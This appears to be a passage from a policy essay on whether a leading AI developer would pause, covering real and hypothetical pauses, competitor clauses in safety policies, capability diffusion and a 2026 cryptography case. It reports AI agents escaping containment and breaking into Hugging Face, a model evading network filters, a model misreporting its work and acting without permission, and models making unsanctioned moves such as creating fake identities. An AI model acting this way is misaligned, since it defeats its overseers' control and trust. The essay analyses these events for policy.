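The result does not justify skipping a pause, because a developer can also launch later and more safely. If people have an average of 40 years left to live, about 0.2 percent of them die each month. Leaving aside any preference for earlier benefits, a month's delay is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of a successful launch by more than about 0.2 percent of its current value. That is close to the threshold of 0.25 percent a month that Gan gives for a lone laboratory.

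The hypothetical company's three-month pause passes this test easily. In Gan's model, it raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25 to 45 percent, a relative increase of 80 percent, when about 0.6 percent would be enough. But if the initial risk were only half a percent, a three-month pause would lead to more deaths than it prevented, even if it removed the danger completely.

Bostrom then adds discounting, differences in the quality of life, and safety research that speeds up once developers have the actual system to study. In many of these cases, the best policy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. This agrees with the plans for a late pause described earlier, but it also gives a leader reason to hurry before the pause and to avoid pausing too long.

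The calculation counts only people alive now. If future generations count too, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction. Bostrom also points out that old, sick or poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch, and less to lose, than young and comfortable people. A government with no foreign rival could therefore still face voters who demand speed and who have better reasons for it than fear of a challenger.

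### Four months ahead or one

The hypothetical company believes it has a usable lead of four months, and it plans to pause for three and keep one in reserve. But it measured that lead against the models its competitors have released. Suppose the foreign competitor might have an unreleased system that cuts the usable lead to one month. If it does, the company can pause for at most one month, and only by giving up its reserve.

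Suppose that the company moves its research compute to safety during the pause. If it pauses for too long, the foreign competitor overtakes it and takes no extra care. Gan's model then gives these risks of catastrophe:

| Company's choice | If it is four months ahead | If it is one month ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for three months | 55% | 75%, and the competitor gets there first |
| Pause for one month | 68% | 68% |

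If the company cares only about avoiding catastrophe, it should choose the longer pause unless it thinks the chance of a close competitor is above about two thirds. If it considers losing to the competitor as bad as a catastrophe (an enmity of 1 in Armstrong and colleagues' model), that threshold drops to 30 percent. A company that put the chance at 40 percent would then pause for one month, even though it thought a four-month lead more likely. If the competitor turned out to be four months behind, the company would have taken a 68 percent risk when the longer pause would have reduced it to 55 percent.

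The company would do better if it could find out during the first month how close the competitor was, because it could then continue the pause whenever its lead was real. With a 30 percent chance of a close competitor, this would lower the average risk from 68 to 59 percent. The calculation leaves out the reserve, which a one-month lead cannot provide in either case.

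## What leading developers have done with a lead

Developers near the lead have held back models and stopped training several times, which gives some evidence of how they behave when delaying has a downside. The relevant facts in each case are whether the developer was ahead, what it lost by delaying, how it used the time, and what its rivals did meanwhile.

A company that keeps a finished model from customers loses sales, but it can still use the model in its own research and start training the next one. If it stops training, it gives up part of its lead. The single-leader argument depends on a leader that will stop training, but in many of the known cases the developer only held back a release.

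### Releases held back before 2026

| Model | Was its developer ahead? | Delay | Use of the time | Rivals meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 | Yes, in generating text | Nine months, to November 2019 | Releasing larger versions in stages and watching for misuse | Two computer science graduates published their own copy in August 2019 |
| Anthropic's first Claude | Unclear, since it had no public product | From summer 2022 to March 2023 | Safety testing, and avoiding the start of a race | OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 |
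| OpenAI's GPT-4 | Yes, by about a year | Seven months from the end of training, to March 2023 | Safety research, testing and adjustment | Anthropic released Claude on the same day |

OpenAI came closer to a comfortable lead with GPT-4 than any other developer has in the recent history of AI. In the safety document released with the model, OpenAI gave the fear of a race as one reason it had spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before the launch. It had also asked forecasters how to avoid speeding up its rivals. They predicted that waiting another six months and launching more quietly would help, but OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without the extra delay.

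GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch's index for 352 days, so OpenAI could probably have launched it six months later and still led for more than five months. But OpenAI could not have known this in March 2023.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused its employees' access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that existing tests had missed, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It then wrote new tests, added monitoring and restored limited access.

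A more serious incident followed in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored them one by one. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI was also cautious because it had early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability in its safety framework.

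OpenAI was not clearly ahead at this point. It had lost first place on Epoch's index in June, though it had Astra in reserve. It spent much of the time on containment, such as isolating its training systems from the internet and testing them against simulated attacks. It moved safety and alignment experiments to the secured systems first, so safety made up a larger share of the work that could resume early.

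The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. The new monitoring takes about 20 percent of the computing power used to run the models it covers. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. In *急踩刹车，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu (刘, 2026) puts OpenAI's second-quarter revenue at $6.7 billion, so even the higher estimate is less than five hours of revenue. Liu also describes investors who were disappointed that OpenAI was growing more slowly than Anthropic, so the commercial pressure against a long delay was considerable.

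Customers hardly noticed this pause. Altman said the pause would affect later models more than the next ones, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about four weeks after recognising the cyberattack risk. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that within a week of that release, the company revealed that an even stronger, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

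The next pause was broader. On 20 September an internal model found a gap in the network filters and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also abandoned the run involved and planned a new one, so it lost work as well as time. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced the restart three weeks later and said it had tightened security and barred internet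 access.

Together the two training pauses lasted about 25 days. In Gan's model, a complete stop of that length with the usual safety effort would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent. The real effect could be smaller, because the August pause covered only part of OpenAI's training. It could also be larger, because better containment might prevent an accident that alignment research would not.

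### A cancelled release

On 28 September OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when doing so might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as for users.

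This time OpenAI was narrowly ahead, with GPT-6 Astra leading Epoch's index. The cancellation was also badly timed for business because it came a day before the company's annual developer conference (AFP, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Anthropic took first place six weeks later, though OpenAI soon roughly caught up. Whether GPT-6.1 would have kept OpenAI in front is unknown, but the company had accepted the risk of losing its lead.

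The cancellation is good evidence that a developer with a narrow lead will sometimes give up a product for safety. It is weaker evidence that a leading developer will slow its research, because OpenAI moved on to making later models safer and expected those models to be even more capable.

Liu also quotes online commenters who suspect that laboratories could use "paused for safety" to explain away training runs that went badly. An outsider would have trouble telling such an excuse from a real safety pause. The suspicion is less convincing where other people have examined the incident, as with the Hugging Face break-in, of which the non-profit METR and Redwood Research published their own account. No comparable outside account supports OpenAI's description of GPT-6.1.

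### Anthropic's Mythos models and its delayed training run

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair important software before attackers had similar tools. It gave up sales by doing this, at a time when OpenAI's released models led Epoch's index and a public launch might have put Anthropic first.

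Limiting who can buy a model does not slow the training of the next one or remove the danger during testing. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. Mythos 5 accounted for most of them.

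Anthropic went further in November. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (Slashdot, 2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, describes a delay of at least six weeks in pre-training the next model, from November to January. Pre-training is the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) gives the same account and adds that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails. But *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Of these two steps, only the training delay clearly uses up research time.

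Anthropic had no clear lead, because OpenAI had caught up two weeks before the announcement. A developer can therefore accept several weeks of delay even in a close race. If Anthropic had stopped all its capability research for those six weeks, the risk in Gan's model would be about 70 percent instead of 75. Delaying one model's pre-training is a smaller step.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project welcomes the essay in which Amodei announced the delay, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so Lifland expects that international coordination will be necessary. Amodei calls a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely.

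### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set out which safeguards each company requires as its models become more dangerous. Both documents have come to include clauses about competitors:

| Date | Document | How competitors affect the promise |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's first policy | Anthropic promises to pause if its models outgrow its safeguards. It allows an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly towards catastrophe. |
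| October 2024 | Anthropic's second version | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if another developer reaches the same danger level without equivalent protection and creates a serious risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's revised framework | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. It must announce the change, judge that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival. |
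| February 2026 | Anthropic's third version | Anthropic drops the general promise to pause. It promises to match or exceed competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it considers itself the leader and the risk of catastrophe significant. |

Anthropic's 2026 clause makes the single-leader argument company policy. The company promises to delay if it is in front but makes no such promise otherwise, because it thinks stopping while others continue would help nobody. That makes a lead more valuable for safety, but the promise is weakest in a close race. If two nearly level companies had both made it, each could sincerely believe the other was ahead, and neither would have to delay.

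OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival prevents the worst outcome, in which two companies keep lowering their standards in response to each other. But the least careful developer can still influence everyone else's standards. A careless follower that reached the relevant danger level could prompt the leader to loosen its safeguards, even if the follower never caught up.

In 2026 the companies did somewhat more than these clauses required. OpenAI attached no condition about competitors to its August pause, and Anthropic delayed its next model although it could have argued that it was not the leader. Neither company has yet faced a delay of many months, when such a clause would matter most.

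### Whether leaders can slow down alone

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg were among them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

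Personal comments from people at AI companies vary. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor is willing to stop alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to voluntarily begin designing coordination mechanisms before the government became involved. Ilya Sutskever, head of the start-up Safe Superintelligence, warned that a badly implemented scheme could make things worse.

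Pachocki wrote on 6 September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The chief executives joined in the following weekend, when Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to control the pace of frontier development. Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within 24 hours.

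Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, sees the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would be better off if all slowed down but none wants to go first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied the same reasoning to countries, arguing that the US could not pause because China would not.

The statements show that people who know the companies well believe a leader cannot slow down alone, but not that they are right. The pauses in August, September and November are direct evidence that a leader can do so for weeks. Leading companies are physically able to stop putting their vast computing power into improving their models, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that they should simply do so.

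Money, as much as rivalry, may keep leading developers from slowing down. Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at multi-trillion-dollar valuations, which they can justify only with steadily better models. Martin observes that AI shares fell after the September calls.

The calls also came from companies with close rivals, which is the situation that supporters of a single leader want to avoid. A supporter can accept all of the July statement and conclude that one developer should get further ahead, but the signatories asked for a way to slow all developers at once.

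### Whether the calls protect incumbents

Some critics, including the Chinese analysts mentioned earlier, think that the companies want rules mainly to keep others out. TechSpot reports that the calls for a slowdown helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit in the US. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, and an agreement to develop AI more slowly can look similar. The leading companies do have business to protect, because customers can switch to open-weight models, which Mills notes can be cheaper to run.

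Whether a rule favours incumbents depends on whom it restrains. Compulsory audits cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. A limit on how fast the most capable systems may advance restrains the leaders first and gives followers time to catch up. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles that Amodei proposed for legislation in November: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Because these include both kinds of rule, the package would restrain the leaders in some ways and favour them in others.

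The July signatories also included people with little incumbent advantage to protect, such as Schulman and Sutskever. Companies' private actions may reveal more than what they sign. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator quoted by Curi and colleagues, says technology companies have long paid lobbyists to oppose what they support in public. A company that called for binding limits while its lobbyists worked against them would deserve much less trust as a single leader.

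### A three-month pause without a precedent

The hypothetical company's plan to stop capability research for three months goes well beyond anything in this record. The longest known delay in training is Anthropic's, which is planned to last six weeks or more and affects only the next model's pre-training. OpenAI held GPT-4 back for seven months, but it was already a finished product.

The leads in the record are also short. Since GPT-4, no company has been so far ahead that it could ignore the others. OpenAI came closest to dominance and declined a delay that its lead allowed, but one decision in 2023 about a much less dangerous model is weak evidence. The cases since then are few, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies. These cases also make developers look more careful than they are, because a company announces the pauses it takes and has no reason to announce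 the ones it considered and rejected.

OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 followed visible failures, and neither began because the company had decided that its lead was long enough to allow a pause. The hypothetical company plans to stop when its AI reaches a certain capability, and it may have no accident to point to when persuading its managers and investors. If it stopped for six weeks, the length of the pause Anthropic planned, and then gave in to pressure, then even if it had moved all its research compute to safety, the risk in Gan's model would be about 65 percent instead of the 55 percent it was aiming for.

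A promise like Anthropic's would not determine whether the company pauses. The company thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its foreign competitor is only a month behind, so its managers could call the company the leader and pause, or cite the competitor and continue, without breaking the promise. A firmer commitment would state in advance how strong the evidence of a close competitor must be to end the pause, and would let someone outside the company judge whether that evidence exists.

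## Testing whether dangerous capabilities can be kept from spreading

The hypothetical company's pause protects the world from a dangerous capability only while nobody else has it. Nonproliferation therefore requires the company to keep its own capabilities from getting out and to stop other developers from building the same ones. It can attempt the first alone, but it needs power over its competitors to do the second.

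### Four things to control

| What can spread | Keeping the leader's own in | Stopping others |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Strong security, no open release | Rules or pressure against open releases by others |
| Methods | Secrecy, small research teams | Classified research, security clearances |
| Chips | Guarding its own data centres | Export controls, monitoring of large data centres |
| Access through a service | Staged access, safeguards against misuse | Regulation that binds every provider |

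Access through a service is the easiest of the four to control, because the developer can restrict it at any time. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI did this in September 2026 by initially limiting Astra's strongest cyberattack abilities to trusted testers. But staged access at one company doesn't stop another from selling a similar model to everyone.

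Most of the methods in the right-hand column need a government. An article in Lawfare warns that official reviews of models before release could miss some of the most serious future risks, which might come from companies' internal use of models. Export controls affect foreign developers, but the AI policy researcher Helen Toner told Wiblin that there was very little agreement on what they were for. A government could also sabotage or bomb foreign data centres, but a rival government could do the same to the leader's.

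States may not need coercion where their interests overlap. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, by American and Chinese members of a long-running dialogue, examines whether the two countries could coordinate to prevent misuse of AI by groups neither controls.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even a small risk per actor adds up across many actors. If each of N actors independently has a 1 percent chance of a harmful release, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^N, or about 10 percent for ten actors and 63 percent for a hundred.

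*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this can happen even if every actor wants the best for everyone. When each acts on its own judgement, the group goes ahead more often than it should, because one actor that overestimates the benefits is enough. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem at auctions, where the winning bidder may well have paid too much.

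Suppose releasing a model would do one unit of net harm, and developers' estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one unit. A single developer then has a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking the release beneficial. With ten developers, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 82 percent. The chance per developer would fall to 1 percent only if the harm were 2.3 units, so the 1 percent figure applies only to a fairly obvious danger.

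Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity, which discourages actors from going ahead alone. For example, each of the ten developers could release a model only if its own estimate of the benefit exceeds 1.1 units. Their combined chance of a harmful release would fall back to 16 percent. At least one of them would also release a model with a true benefit of one unit 99.8 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for a lone developer, because ten independent estimates contain more information than one. Ten developers can therefore do better than a single leader, but only if they all follow a suitable rule.

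*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that history does not clearly support a rule against acting alone, as even the paper that introduced the rule concedes. Such a rule would also have stopped people who were right when everyone else was wrong.

### When mistakes are not independent

*Unilateralist's curse*, from Effective Altruism Concepts, notes that the argument assumes actors decide independently. AI developers hire from the same pool of researchers, use similar tests and read the same papers, so they are likely to share some blind spots. The next table shows how much shared blind spots matter if each actor still has a 1 percent chance of a harmful release. In the middle column, half of that chance comes from a mistake that all the actors would make.

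| Actors | Independent mistakes | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 40% | 1% |

A single leader would probably have the shared blind spots too, so reducing the number of actors removes only the part of the risk that is independent from one actor to the next.

Developers also differ in how careful they are. Suppose nine developers each have a 0.1 percent chance of a harmful release and a tenth has a 9.1 percent chance. The average is still 1 percent and the total about 10 percent. Removing the nine careful developers lowers the total only to 9.1 percent, while removing the reckless one lowers it to 0.9 percent. A leader that can stop only its more responsible competitors therefore reduces the total risk very little.

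The risk of spread grows with time as well as with the number of developers. If a single leading developer has a 1 percent chance each year of leaking or releasing a dangerous capability, its chance over ten years is about 10 percent.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, published in 2019, concerns a world with an enormous number of dangerous actors. According to the hypothesis, at some level of technology civilisation almost certainly suffers devastation by default. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary of his article, gives his threshold for devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than 50 percent lasting over a decade.

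"By default" refers to Bostrom's "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everybody strongly opposes, global governance is weak, and people's motives vary so widely that somebody will want to cause destruction. In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, ordinary people can make a nuclear weapon from easily obtained materials. If a million people could do so, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using the weapon in a given year, the chance of an attack that year would be 63 percent. The chance would be the same with a hundred people who each had a 1 percent chance of using it.

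Bostrom concludes that making such a world safe would take far stronger preventive policing and global governance, neither of which a leading AI company can provide. A dominant state might be able to, but it would have to watch everyone who could build the weapon, including people in other countries. That would give it the kind of power that critics of a single leader fear.

The hypothesis does not imply that our own world is vulnerable. The economist Robin Hanson writes in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he has yet to see data showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He also worries that policies designed around extreme cases tend to be bad. In August 2026, more than 100 companies warned that AI was making sophisticated cyberattacks cheaper and easier, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).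 The companies know the technology well, but their warning is weaker evidence than the measured trend Hanson asked for.

### How fast a capability becomes cheap

The number of actors able to build a given AI depends heavily on what it costs. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how fast better methods reduce the compute needed to train a model of fixed ability. They put 179 models on one capability scale, then used three families of Meta's Llama models to measure how much extra compute improves a model when the method stays the same. The average was 0.168 units of capability for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Leading models improved by 0.297 units a year more than their extra compute could explain, so the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year by a factor of

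e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The estimate is very uncertain, with a range from no improvement at all to a factor of 50. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of about 3. For a capability that costs $1 billion to train today, the figures imply:

| Yearly improvement | Cost after two years | Cost after three years | Time until it costs $1 million |
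|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $111 million | $37 million | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | $28 million | $4.6 million | 3.9 years |
| 50-fold | $400,000 | $8,000 | 1.8 years |

Cheaper chips would reduce the cost further. If computing power per dollar also rises by 30% a year, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates, the $28 million falls to about $16 million. Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models from their calculation, so a developer that copied a stronger model might pay even less. But the table covers only the final training run, and a newcomer also has to pay for staff, data and failed experiments. It also has to learn the better methods, which takes longer if the leading companies keep them secret.

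An obstacle that raises rivals' costs delays them by a fixed amount of time. If export controls made compute ten times as expensive for a foreign developer, a sixfold yearly improvement in efficiency would cancel the increase after about 15 months. It would take 25 months if the yearly improvement were threefold, and seven if it were fiftyfold.

A rival would keep improving even if its chip supply were frozen. Ho and colleagues found that the best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, and estimated that a developer with a fixed amount of compute would still gain about 0.3. A rival six months behind is 0.275 units below the leader's present level. With no additional compute, it would reach that level in about 11 months instead of six, provided it kept learning better methods at the usual rate. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, it could take anywhere from about seven months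 to almost three years.

Monitoring also gets harder, because inspectors have to cover ever smaller clusters of chips. A capability that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 2,800 in two years, 460 in three and 13 in five, if the sixfold annual trend continued and training took just as long. Inspectors who could find every cluster of 100,000 chips couldn't watch every group of 13. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that automated AI research could make methods improve faster.

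Nuclear nonproliferation had an advantage over efforts to keep AI capabilities from spreading. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* describes the huge effort that enforcing nonproliferation took, including decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. But enforcement was at least partly possible because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, and no new method has cut the required amount by a factor of six every year.

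A lead by itself therefore only delays the spread of a capability. To prevent the spread, the leader would also have to keep its rivals, and then a growing number of smaller developers, from acquiring the capability for as long as it stayed dangerous. The delay can be far shorter than training costs suggest, because a developer that publishes its model's weights lets others skip the cost of training. The best open-weight models were only about four months behind the frontier in early 2026, by Epoch AI's more generous definition of catching up.

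### Why the leader can stay ahead anyway

The same improvements that let small developers catch up with today's frontier also help the leader move beyond it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, which makes a given level of performance cheaper to reach, from a performance effect, which lets a given budget buy better performance. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A developer spending $1,000 in 2021 could train a much better one.

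In their model, a dangerous capability appears first at the developer that spends the most on compute. A company with a moderate budget reaches it later, and individuals later still. By then the leader has a stronger model, which may help it counter misuse of the weaker ones, for example by finding and repairing software flaws before attackers discover them. Oversight of a few large developers can therefore deal with the most severe risks for a time, but only if those developers test thoroughly enough to notice what their models can do.

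Pilz and colleagues identify several situations in which this advantage fails:

- **Performance reaches a ceiling.** Once better models are no more useful for a task, followers catch up and the leader has no stronger defence to offer.
- **Attack is much easier than defence.** An AI that understands proteins very well might still not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.
- **The dangerous model is small.** AlphaFold, the protein-structure predictor, took about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, a general model from the same year. Similar tools could help somebody to develop biological weapons, so a leader in general AI might not be the first to have such a capability.

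Nonproliferation matters most in fields where defence is weakest. Biology is a leading candidate, but some of its dangerous tools may already be cheap to train and therefore hard to keep from spreading.

### Using the delay to build defences

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, when society knows roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For cyberattacks, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building defensive tools with the best available models, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biological attacks, her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines that work against many diseases. She offers these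 as a sketch rather than as expert recommendations.

Toner argues against Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang's strategy for keeping dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. She accepts that each measure may be useful but thinks they cannot prevent access indefinitely. Restricting the most advanced systems, which always need large computing clusters, is much easier than restricting a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox. Export controls might limit how many developers can build a cluster of 100,000 chips, but they cannot stop someone from setting up eight chips in a basement.

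She still favours short delays, such as keeping new frontier models private for a while, because they lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts also lengthen it by letting defenders start preparing before the capability exists. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that restricting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that restrictions block beneficial uses along with harmful ones. It recommends combining restrictions with adaptation.

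The buffer may be too short. Toner doubts that society would cope if several new threats and other upheavals arrived together within a few years. She warns that even a single threat could cause huge damage if the buffer proved very short or the necessary defences very hard to build. The companies that signed the August letter thought organisations had only months to prepare. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes their hope of using "the defenders' window" to repair weaknesses that had built up over years.

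Toner limits her argument to misuse by people. She is much less confident that societies could adapt to AI systems that are smarter than humans and act against them. Delaying the most advanced systems may help more against that danger than preparing for them, but the delay would still be temporary, because an AI capable of taking over would also become cheaper to build each year. The leader would have to use the time to find either an alignment method that everyone else could adopt or a defence that worked without one.

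### The cryptography case

In the second half of 2026, AI companies learned how hard it is to contain a dangerous discovery. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes improved attacks on a new digital signature scheme and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic published the attacks because they did not affect any system in use.

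Later findings were more serious. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that each company's researchers had independently found flaws in the mathematics behind some of the encryption used online. The flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies reported them to the US government, restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and kept their methods secret. They also strengthened safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

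The National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, reportedly wanted more and asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with it (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report, cites unnamed sources who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused, Anthropic as early as October. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, says it is unclear whether all of them did, and the companies' statement does not mention a pause. According to the Reuters sources, the NSA is also considering security clearances for sensitive work and a right to see significant findings first.

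The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomed careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. She argued that cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI laboratories. The security expert Christopher Soghoian made the same point to Reuters: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

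Two competing companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that others with similar models could too. But both companies are at the frontier, and VandeHei reports that they had not broken the encryption and thought they could plausibly do so only with enough compute. A follower with fewer chips might find a weakness and still be unable to exploit it for some time.

The government was much better at keeping the discoveries secret than it could be at stopping others from making them. VandeHei reports that the secret held for months, even though officials feared that China might steal the work. But an American agency has no authority over Chinese laboratories, and one of the Reuters sources complained that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. Secrecy also conflicted with defence, because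 the government had to announce that weaknesses existed to persuade organisations to replace vulnerable encryption. In doing so, it revealed to foreign researchers that the search was worth their effort.

The remaining time is short. If the discoveries date from October and Chinese laboratories are 90 days behind, they might make similar ones in January 2027. Most estimates put the gap at four to nine months, which would mean between February and July. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, and they have known about the problem longer than almost anyone. Many other organisations will probably take longer.

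Defenders can also adapt relatively easily in cryptography, because a replacement already exists and they mainly have to install it. If the companies had instead discovered an easy way to make a new pathogen, the same few months might have been far too short to develop and distribute a vaccine.

### What six months of lead can delay

Suppose the hypothetical company finds that its new model can break into the control systems of power grids. The model cost $1 billion to train, and the nearest competitor will match it in six months. If that competitor publishes its weights, everyone will have the capability then. If nobody publishes or leaks anything, a group with $10 million will have to wait about 31 months, assuming costs fall sixfold each year. The company's lead therefore guarantees at most six months of delay, and the other 25 depend on its competitors keeping their weights unpublished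 and secure. The company's government could forbid the two domestic competitors to publish, but the foreign one could still end the delay by publishing its weights.

The company can use its six months to help grid operators find and repair their weaknesses while it carries out its planned pause. But its estimate of four usable months assumed that it would keep its best model away from outsiders. If it gave the operators access, and rivals used that access to copy the model and gained a month, the company would have to give up its reserve or shorten its pause to two months, which is riskier. It could avoid most of this risk by running the model itself and giving the operators only the list of flaws it found, but its staff would have to do work that the operators could have done themselves.

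## Testing whether the leader would act as one

The hypothetical company can pause for three months, help power grid operators and keep a month in reserve only if somebody can make the whole company do so. Supporters of a single leader usually assume that somebody can, which means they treat the leader as a unitary actor.

### The coordination claim at its strongest

Four developers that want to slow down together have to agree on a limit, and each has to check that the other three keep to it. That makes six pairs in which either developer might suspect the other of cheating. If one developer is abroad, governments have to negotiate as well. A single project avoids all of this because its head can stop every training run the same day with one order.

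Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, adds that a government project could set one standard for when to pause, and less careful companies could not gain an advantage by ignoring it. The project would not need the clauses about competitors that Anthropic and OpenAI have written into their safety policies. But she also expects that fear of foreign adversaries could tempt the project to tolerate some risk of catastrophe.

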